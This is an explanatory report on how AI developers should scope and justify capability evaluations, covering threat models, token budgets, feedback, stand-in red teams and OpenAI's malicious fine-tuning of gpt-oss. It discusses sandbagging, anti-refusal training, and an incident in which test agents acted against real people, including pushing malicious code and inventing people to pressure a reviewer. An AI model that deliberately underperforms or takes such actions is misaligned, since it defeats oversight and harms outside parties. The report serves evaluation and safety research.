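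If the attacker can fine-tune the model, the description should also include data and training compute. Goemans and colleagues warn that a state may have a private database of software weaknesses, and fine-tuning on it may work better than anything the evaluators can do with public data. The compute figure shows how long the testers trained the model before giving up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its plans to match attackers' efforts. The developer had promised to consider attackers' resources, but the reviewers wanted to know what resources it assumed and how much compute it used for fine-tuning. Without these figures, a reader could take a short attempt that used little compute as evidence that the model stays harmless after any amount of training.

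The inference budget, tools and number of attempts in the threat model should match the attacker's means. Larger token budgets have raised success rates in cyber tests, and extra attempts can do the same. Zhang asks whether testers should count a task as solved if any of 5 attempts succeeds, or any of 100, given the attacker's time and money. At $3 per million output tokens, the price Zhang quotes for one Chinese model in April 2026, $1,000 buys about 333 million tokens. A developer that describes an attacker with $1,000 but stops each test at one million tokens has tested a much smaller budget than the one it described.

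The developer should state what feedback the attacker gets after each attempt. An error message, for example, may show what went wrong, which the attacker would otherwise have to guess. If people take part in the test, the developer should also state the time limit. Zhang points out that participants may spend the first part of a session getting used to the environment, which a real attacker with several months would already have done.

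Attackers may also use other AI models, hired experts or laboratory equipment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time can miss what two can do together, for instance when one is good at ideas and the other at practical details. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that an open model, with help from a safeguarded one, closed about 40% of the gap between it and a stronger, unrestricted model on a set of hazardous tasks. If the threat model omits other AI models, readers may mistake a finding about what one model can do alone for a finding about what people can do with it.

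### Test conditions, expiry date and margin

The developer should say whether safeguards were on or off during the test, because otherwise a reader may mistake refusal for inability. With safeguards on, every refusal counts as a failure at the task, and the result holds only while the safeguards work. A test with safeguards off measures ability more directly. Its bound should also hold for the protected version, provided that the training used to remove refusals did not make the model less capable.

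A low score could also come from a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Most arguments that rule out a capability assume that the model performed as well as it could, and the developer should state this assumption along with any evidence for it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the model could have done more.

Results need an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum observes that techniques for getting more out of a model often improve rapidly after its release, and suggests that developers allow for this improvement or treat results as valid for a limited time. A developer may know which tools its claim covered, but someone who reads the claim two years later can't tell unless it is dated.

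A threat model should list its exclusions in a separate entry, because readers may assume that a test covers whatever its description fails to mention. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional cyberattacks, which testers can list and try, from entirely new kinds, which nobody can yet describe well enough to test, and propose watching for the new kinds after release. A developer that follows this advice should state that its test result does not cover new kinds of attack. It also helps to tell readers where to find guidance on what is excluded. For example, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes tests of AI agents that use tools or carry out long tasks, and names other guides that deal with them.

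The last entry is the safety margin, with a reason for its size. Goemans and colleagues recommend thresholds conservative enough that a better method or a private dataset would not immediately make the model dangerous. Without a margin, a company could present a score of 39% against a threshold of 40% as proof of safety. A margin cannot make up for a missing entry elsewhere. Ten percentage points may be enough to cover better prompts, but if nobody has studied fine-tuning, there is no basis for assuming that they cover it too.

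### Three assumptions behind a rule-out

Even after giving a complete description, the developer still has premises to defend. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish and justify these premises, and they name three for existing models.

The first assumption is comprehensive threat modelling: the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. The second is that the proxy tasks are valid, so a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous task either. The third is adequate elicitation, which means the evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability for the threat in question. The coverage assumption concerns elicitation. A company could choose the right scenarios and tasks but miss a much better way of prompting the model. It could also elicit the model's best performance on tasks that have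 little to do with the harm.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse by people. The evaluators need to find every route to harm that malicious people would find, but not every route that exists. Experts in biology or computer security can help, although the job is much harder if the attackers include a well-funded state. To choose good proxies, the evaluators must understand the routes as well as the attackers do. For elicitation, they can use fine-tuning and a helpful-only model, while the public has only monitored API access.

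None of these comparisons is available for a model that acts on its own. It might find a route that no human has thought of, or use a route in a way that doesn't require the skills the proxy tasks test. Evaluators would have to elicit nearly all of the model's abilities, possibly while it was deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation in this case.

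Their distinction seems right, but the case for guarantees against human misuse is weaker than it first appears. A criminal can ask the model for ideas, so the criminal's options include any route the model can find and explain. As models get better at research and planning, evaluators will have to consider what a person and a model could discover together. Evaluators' advantages also shrink when a developer publishes the weights, since attackers can then fine-tune the model too. Evaluators would then have to rely on more skill, better data or more compute than the attackers have.

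### When failing a proxy rules out the harm

Of all the assumptions, test scores provide the least support for the assumption that the proxies are valid. Failure on a proxy rules out a harm only if success on that proxy is necessary for the harm, so the conclusion fails if there is even one way to cause the harm without that ability.

Suppose the proxy is finding an unknown flaw in a water company's software, and the model fails every time. An attacker could still ask it to write an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password, which requires no software flaw. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from biology. Experts may agree that coming up with ideas for new biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that is bad at this could still help an attacker in a way that nobody evaluated.

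An evaluator can repair the argument by listing the routes to the harm and finding, for each one, at least one necessary step that the model cannot help the attacker complete. If the model fails at a necessary step on only two of three routes, the attacker can take the third. The attacker can also take a route that the evaluator left off the list. So to show that a set of proxies is valid, an evaluator must also defend the threat modelling.

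An easy proxy is often better for ruling a capability out, even if success on it is not sufficient for the harm. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample report on a multiple-choice test about solving problems in a laboratory. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with the real work, so a model that scores below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, very likely lacks expert ability. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of that ability and calls for further testing. Passing a very hard test is strong evidence of ability, but a model that fails it may still be able to commit an easier crime.

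One weakness of the test, according to the sample report, is that about 30% of its questions concern techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. Suppose each question has four options, and a model answers 70% of the relevant questions correctly but can only guess at the others. It would score about 57% overall (0.7 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 56.5). This is below the undergraduates' 60%, so the evaluators would rule the ability out even though the model scored above 60% on the relevant questions.

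### Declared exclusions in FUSE

*FUSE*, published in September 2026, gives an example of a declared scope. It tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. It assumes an attacker who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and who can send repeated queries to a commercial API. It excludes tampering with a model's training, attacks on the surrounding software, images and other non-text output, long tasks by autonomous agents, and actual harm after release.

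Even with good scores, the results therefore cannot show what someone could do by fine-tuning downloaded weights. The list of exclusions doesn't mention fine-tuning by attackers, but the access entry rules it out by limiting attackers to queries, so readers have to check both. The results also cannot show whether a novice could turn a model's answer into a weapon, because the test covers only the text. For cyberattacks, there is only a pilot study with three models and 16 scenarios.

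The scores for resisting pressure also depend on the company's service, not just the model. In each scenario, a red-team program made five requests, adjusting each to the previous reply. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.6 out of 100, but 78.5% of its turns came back empty, apparently because a filter had blocked them, and *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a refusal. In the 37 scenarios with no empty replies, the model scored 98.8. If it had failed completely in every scenario where the filter blocked all five replies, its overall score would have been 28.8 instead of 99.6. These data don't show where between those two scores the unfiltered model would fall.

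The paper uses the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. This is reasonable because the AI judge that graded the answers scored them about 24 points higher than human experts did for defence and 18 points higher for harm. The paper is less cautious when it says that the evaluation "conservatively bounds" the help available to a non-expert who has prepared red-team templates. The prompts draw on expert material that a novice could not easily write. But five requests from one family of strategies can bound what such a person could achieve only if longer or different conversations would not work much better, and that coverage assumption still needs justification.

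### A worked example

The table below specifies a cyber evaluation of a fictional model, Tern 1.0. Its developer plans to sell access without releasing the weights.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model | Tern 1.0, as released |
| Actor and goal | One person without hacking experience who wants to disrupt a water company |
| Harm and threshold | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice; apprentices solve 40% of the test tasks |
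| Proxy tasks | 100 capture-the-flag tasks, half on finding weaknesses and half on exploiting them |
| Access | The company's chat service and API; no fine-tuning; weights secure |
| Skill, money, data and training compute | Basic computer skills; $1,000; public data; no training compute |
| Inference budget and attempts | 20 million tokens per attempt; 10 attempts per task |
| Tools and feedback | A web browser and a way to run code; the attacker sees error messages and knows at once when a flag is correct |
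| Other models and resources | No other AI model; no paid experts |
| Safeguards | Off: the testers use a helpful-only version |
| Model's effort | Assumed to be its best, with separate evidence |
| Period | Six months from release |
| Exclusions | Organised groups and states, company insiders, new kinds of attack, and Tern acting on its own |
| Best result | 18 of 100 tasks solved |
| Safety margin | 10 percentage points, based on how much the score varied between methods |

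The entries are consistent if tokens cost $5 per million, because ten attempts at 20 million tokens each would use up the attacker's $1,000. If the testers had stopped each attempt at 2 million tokens, they would have tested an attacker with a budget of $100 instead of the $1,000 in the threat model.

From this the developer may publish one sentence:

> This claim covers the first six months after release. It applies to a person without hacking experience who uses Tern 1.0 through our chat service or API, with the listed tools, no other AI model, and at most ten attempts per task of 20 million tokens each. Such a person cannot get Tern to solve more than 28% of our test tasks, provided that Tern performed as well as it could when we tested it and that no method within this scope beats ours by more than 10 percentage points.

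This claim is much longer than "Tern cannot carry out cyberattacks", and it covers only the test tasks. To conclude that Tern will not raise such a person to apprentice level against a water company, the developer must also assume that anyone at that level, with Tern's help, would solve at least 40% of the tasks. An attacker who gets in with a deceptive email might solve fewer, so the developer would have to test that route separately or exclude it.

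The 28% limit still applies after some changes to the table. For example, the attacker in the table has ten attempts and can do everything that a person with five attempts can do, so the limit also covers that person. Other changes put the attacker outside the limit's scope.

If the weights leak, the sentence is still true of people who use the company's service, but it is no longer enough for judging the danger from Tern. A thief who ran the model unchanged, with the same tools and number of tokens, would probably do no better than 28%, because the testers had already removed the refusals. But the thief can also fine-tune the model, and may be able to run it more cheaply than the company's customers can. The company would need to run a new test that includes fine-tuning, and could not wait six months to do so.

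The sentence also doesn't cover a tenfold rise in the budget, to 200 million tokens per attempt. The developer would have to run the test again or show how Tern's score rises with its budget. If the new score were 26% and the same margin still seemed reasonable, the limit would be 36%, below the threshold. If it were 31%, the limit would be 41% and the argument for release would fail. If the price of tokens fell by 90%, a person with $1,000 could afford the larger budget, and the original sentence would no longer describe what that person could do.

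Adding a second model breaks the condition that the attacker uses no other AI. That condition is the least realistic entry in the table, since anyone can download an open-weight model. Suppose the second model solves 35% of the tasks alone and 45% together with Tern. Each model is below the 40% threshold but the pair is above it, so a test of Tern alone would miss the danger. If instead the second model solved 44% alone and 45% with Tern, the attacker would already be over the threshold without Tern, which would add very little. Zhang calls this added danger marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already reach. To measure it, the developer would have to test Tern, the second model and the pair, and repeat the tests when a stronger second model came out.

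## How much do compute, tools and attempts change the result?

Whether Tern's limit would still hold with a larger budget depends on how steeply its score rises as the budget grows. Several teams have measured how much real models' scores change when testers alter the test conditions but not the weights. The change is a fraction of a percentage point in some tests, while in others the score rises from almost zero to full marks.

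### GPT-4 Turbo and CyberSecEval 2

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One group of tests covered buffer overflows, flaws in which input spills past the memory a program has set aside for it. The model had to exploit the flaw to make a small program print a score that the program could not print in normal use. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt this kind of attack or defence.

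Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model saw the program's code and had to answer without writing out any reasoning or trying anything. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason at length over up to 16 steps, look up parts of the code, run its own scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime also checked automatically whether a solution worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

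These scores include partial credit, so 0.05 does not mean the model solved 5% of the tasks, though Barnett and Thiergart describe it that way when arguing against upper bounds. With Meta's original prompt, Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 from one attempt, 0.12 from ten and 0.20 from twenty. Every success was a half-mark for an input of about the right length, so they expected the score to level off near 0.50 however many attempts they added. An evaluator who increased only the number of attempts might have taken 0.50 for the model's limit.

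Even one sentence could change the score. When Glazunov and Brand added to the prompt that the program had a flaw to exploit, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with twenty attempts.

In a second group of tests, on more complex memory errors, some of Naptime's apparent gain came from changes to the test. Meta's results file, *exploit tests*, gives GPT-4 Turbo 0.16, and Naptime reached 0.76 with twenty attempts. But Glazunov and Brand had also added a more reliable memory-error detector, and many programs had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After they removed the easy solution and used the same detector for both methods, twenty attempts scored 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. Better elicitation still made a large difference, but less than half as much as the first comparison suggested.

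### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

Naptime changed the tools, the number of steps and the room for reasoning at once, so its results do not show how much each contributed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), kept to one simple scaffold and varied the inference budget. Its main experiment tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations). It also reused AISI's results on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, although no benchmark covers all of them.

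Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the benchmarks' defaults. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they added context compaction to help it use this budget. When a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In five runs per task, the feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right. In another five, it showed only that the system had saved the answer. A run ended early if another model judged that three or more submissions in a row were essentially the same.

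The table shows how much the average score rose between each benchmark's usual budget and the new limit, with both feedback conditions combined. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the largest. Some comparisons cover a much wider range of budgets than others, so the last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
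|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are also the least certain, because each has a spread almost as large as the gain. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems.

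TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points looks small because the new limit was only 37% above the largest usual budget, 7.3 million tokens. That budget corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours. Most tasks normally get far less, since the time limits start at 10 minutes and have a median of 15. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A reader who saw only the 1.3-point gain could easily conclude that TerminalBench scores hardly depend on compute.

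McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the token limit with its score at half the limit. They called the curve flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, but their HealthBench scores had flattened within that benchmark's usual 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while the later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five models' scores flattened before the limit without feedback, and four did with feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

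### The two cyber benchmarks

One of the cyber benchmarks is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI ran ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at the token limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post about joint work with Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

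AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A company that tested only at 2 million tokens and added a margin of 10 points would announce a limit of 15%, half of what an attacker could get with the larger token budget. The score in this example rises by about 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. If it continued to rise at that rate, the model would pass 40%, the danger threshold in the Tern example, at about 180 million tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, one such attempt would cost a little over $200, and the attacker in Tern's threat model has $1,000.

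The other cyber benchmark, The Last Ones, is the simulated 32-step attack from AISI's earlier test of Mythos Preview. The model tries to steal data from a protected internal database and is scored on the share of steps it completes. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on this attack and on one against a simulated industrial control system, and saw no plateau in performance as they increased the budget.

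McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three were still improving at the limit. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skills to get further, while Mythos Preview probably had less left to gain because it was already completing most of the attack on average. According to AISI, no model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, and could not have distinguished Mythos Preview's failures from those of a model that lacked the ability to complete the attack.

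### How to read a curve

If the score is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model would achieve with a larger budget. A conditional bound can still be valid. If the declared scope ends at 50 million tokens because the attacker cannot afford more, the evaluator needs to know the score at 50 million, and may not need to know how much higher it would be at 500 million. But when the score is still rising, the bound depends heavily on the estimate of the attacker's budget.

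A flat curve is easier to misread, because using the tokens differently might still help even when longer runs do not. HealthBench is the clearest case in the study, since longer runs added almost nothing. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten independent runs and counted the best result, the share of medical conversations in which the models reached a set mark rose from 50% to 78%. In at least 99% of HealthBench runs, the model stopped because it kept giving the same answer, and few runs came close to using all 10 million tokens. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if something made it keep trying new approaches.

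Dividing a token budget among several short runs does not always help. On Humanity's Last Exam it raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it added less than 3 points even at the full budget. With smaller budgets it lowered the success rate on those two benchmarks, because each run ended before the model could make progress. The declared scope should therefore specify whether the budget is spent on one long run or several short ones, as well as the total number of tokens.

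Limits on turns or time and poor handling of a long run's history can also flatten a curve artificially. McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold without adapting it to any benchmark, so they present their results as a conservative lower bound. This caution applies equally to their flat and rising curves.

Evaluators can't increase the budget forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Irregular has proposed using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that nearly every run fails, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. An attacker gets the most successes for the money at the lowest point. But that is a poor place to stop a test meant to support an upper limit, because an attacker who badly wants one particular result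 may pay well above the lowest rate. AISI is working on a more suitable rule, a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether larger budgets still let the model solve harder tasks.

### Why a fixed budget hides more in newer models

On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models scored higher at the limit and gained more from each increase in the budget. The models' order on both measures nearly matched their release order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

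One reason is that long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time skilled people take over a task with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task needed millions. Week-long work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This doesn't change the score of an older model that would have failed those tasks anyway, but it lowers the score of a newer model that could have solved them.

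AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the year's releases, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator who saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

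The problem with small budgets is worst for hard tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared how many tokens newer and older models used on tasks they could already solve. Newer models used fewer on four of the six benchmarks compared, so a small budget may become more adequate for easy tasks over time. Newer models also benefited less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones. An evaluator who uses ten short runs because they suited last year's model could therefore underestimate this year's model.

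Tasks can also become too easy to measure a new model. The longest task in AISI's capture-the-flag set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is already an extrapolation. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so it could not tell how quickly their success rates would fall on longer tasks.

AISI has since built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it with cyber safeguards disabled, while both Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

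### Does the attacker know when an answer is right?

Telling a model whether its answer is correct can improve its results as much as a large increase in the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, though on TerminalBench it let models get most of the benefit of resubmitting within 5 submissions instead of 14.

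Not all attackers can tell whether an answer is correct. A novice choosing among laboratory protocols, for example, cannot. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider correctness feedback most realistic for tasks that already have an outside check, such as running the code.

Their scoring was generous even for runs without feedback, because it counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, although the model could not know which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A real user without an answer key would have to choose among the submissions and would sometimes choose badly.

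Testing with feedback is safer for setting an upper limit, because the resulting bound also covers attackers who lack feedback, although it may greatly overstate what they can do. The two cyber benchmarks provided feedback. Models learned when they had completed the task, but got no hints about partial progress.

### A protocol for elicitation experiments

Two teams could easily test the same model under such different conditions that their results aren't comparable. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that AISI adopted to make its teams' work more consistent. The techniques it covers include better prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several replies, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research showing that such techniques can improve performance by as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold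 would.

Under the checklist, researchers should establish a baseline, decide in advance how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. Glazunov and Brand similarly reran Meta's original prompt before testing their own method. They needed this baseline to separate the effect of Naptime from that of the new error detector. Researchers must also avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks influences the development of the method. If a team adjusts its prompts on the same tasks it later reports results for, the score may overstate how well those prompts would work on new tasks.

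Researchers following the checklist should also find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might plausibly help. AISI treats some of this advice as provisional because it depends on intuition and experience.

Teams also report the methods that did not work. AISI says it does this to avoid duplicated effort, but these reports are also useful for the coverage assumption. An evaluator who tried 15 quite different methods and found that none beat the previous best by more than 2 points has some reason to propose a small margin. If the evaluator publishes only the best method, outsiders can't tell whether the team tried 15 methods or one.

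The protocol also connects elicitation to the threat model. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, so a system of many cooperating agents may be a fair test for a well-funded group but go far beyond what a novice could build. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets and to justify their choice of feedback and number of submissions. They reviewed 61 published accounts, including developers' reports, benchmark papers and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

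### Internet access after an incident

A test can match the threat model when evaluators design it but no longer match it later. AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber tests, because a capable attacker would have it, and models could use that access to download tools. AISI also had the developers' cyber filters switched off.

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm. AISI had judged the risk of open access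 acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and began monitoring tests as they ran. Evaluators must now justify internet access, which used to be the default. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

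The restrictions were necessary, but they can weaken the evidence from a failed test. Criminals will connect their agents to the internet, and a model's failure without internet access applies to those attackers only if the evaluator can show that access would not have helped much. Evaluators could stock the closed network with the tools and documents that an attacker would probably download. AISI aims to keep its tests realistic with fine-grained controls, which may allow something similar. A developer that compares scores from before and after the restrictions should also check whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or only the loss of internet access.

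A threat model should also list among its exclusions any methods that evaluators forbid. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and had not previously thought they needed that instruction. If future tests include it, an agent's failure will not show that attackers who let their agents deceive employees would fail too.

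## Can testers stand in for stronger or unknown attackers?

A developer cannot try every attack in a declared scope, but it can use testers as stand-ins for the attackers. If the testers are better at finding attacks than the people they represent, those people will probably find nothing that works better than what the testers found. Using stand-in attackers is the most promising way to support the coverage assumption, because a developer can at least estimate how many people might attack a model, how skilled they are and how much they can spend, even though it cannot count the possible attacks.

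### Comparing labour and skill

Redwood Research, which calls the stand-in a "bounding adversary", gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who represent lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each member is probably more skilled. The terrorists can also use methods that other people invent, and the open-source community as a whole is more capable than any red team. But when that community publishes a better way to fine-tune or scaffold a model, the red team can read about it too, so it keeps its lead over the terrorists.

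This argument works for human attackers but not for a model that underperforms in tests on purpose.

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, which makes the comparison more exact because a testing team can be ahead on five and behind on the sixth. Zhang also describes a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks attackers who might steal a model's weights. One professional with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment ranks near the bottom, and a large company's red team can beat that person on every attribute. The highest-priority operations of the most capable states rank at the top, and they may have years to work and data that no company can get. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even extensive evaluations could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

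A red team can also be better than every individual attacker and still miss what one of them finds. Suppose the team has a 50% chance of discovering a particularly effective method, while each of 100 attackers has only a 2% chance. If the attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer that compares its team with a typical attacker overlooks this, but Redwood Research's example avoids the problem by comparing the team with all the likely terrorists together.

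Attackers may also share what they make. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse an open-weight model:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
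- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computers are comparable to those of an AI developer.

A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. Testers who stand in for ordinary users therefore have to be as capable as the strongest group likely to publish its work, even if the users themselves could not fine-tune a model.

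### Attackers with methods from the future

A red team can keep up with published research only while it is still working. If it finishes in August and someone publishes a much better scaffold in December, attackers can use a method the team never tried. Redwood Research therefore doubts that a team can represent the whole research community. It suggests repeating the evaluation and forecasting how much methods will improve.

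Tse and colleagues list changes that should lead a developer to test again, including new training data, new post-training methods, new tools or agent abilities, and a new form of release. The developer makes most of these changes itself. A better scaffold built by an outsider might not count as any of them, so the developer also needs to retest on a schedule, even when its own model has not changed.

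If a second test gives a worrying result after an open release, the developer can still warn defenders and adjust its next release, but it cannot undo the last one. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to more people, and finally as full weights. This gave the company more testers while it could still decide not to release the weights. Tests before an open release still have to cover the attackers who may appear for as long as anyone uses the model.

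### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported only how often their models refused harmful requests.

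The declared attacker has technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and a large compute budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. The attacker can do substantial further training but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That last limit is sensible, because someone who could build an equal model would gain little from this one. But the limit depends more on the attacker's expertise than on the budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker would still need to pay for data, staff and failed experiments, and to know how to do the work. The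 description also gives no time limit, although someone with two years could try far more than someone with two months.

The team was a very strong stand-in for most criminals. It used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods and assembled some of its biology data with more expertise than a novice would have.

The malicious fine-tuning had two parts. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0% while its scores on general benchmarks held steady. The team then used domain training to try to improve the model's dangerous skills. For biology, they trained it to answer questions with the help of a web browser. They also trained it to find errors in laboratory protocols, because early experiments showed that it was furthest behind experts at this task. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264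 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

### Biology results and the comparison with o3

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that its closed model o3 was below this threshold, so Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as a benchmark. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

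The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Its largest gain, on long-form questions about biological threats, shows why the team had to remove the refusals. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the experts' level.

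The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as the earlier judgment about o3. If the tests missed a dangerous ability in both models, gpt-oss could match o3 on every score and still be dangerous. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI had more experience with o3, and two models that score similarly on several different tests are less likely to differ greatly in a related skill.

### Cyber results and the missing control

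Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance much less. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the measurement uncertainty. In its model card, OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3.

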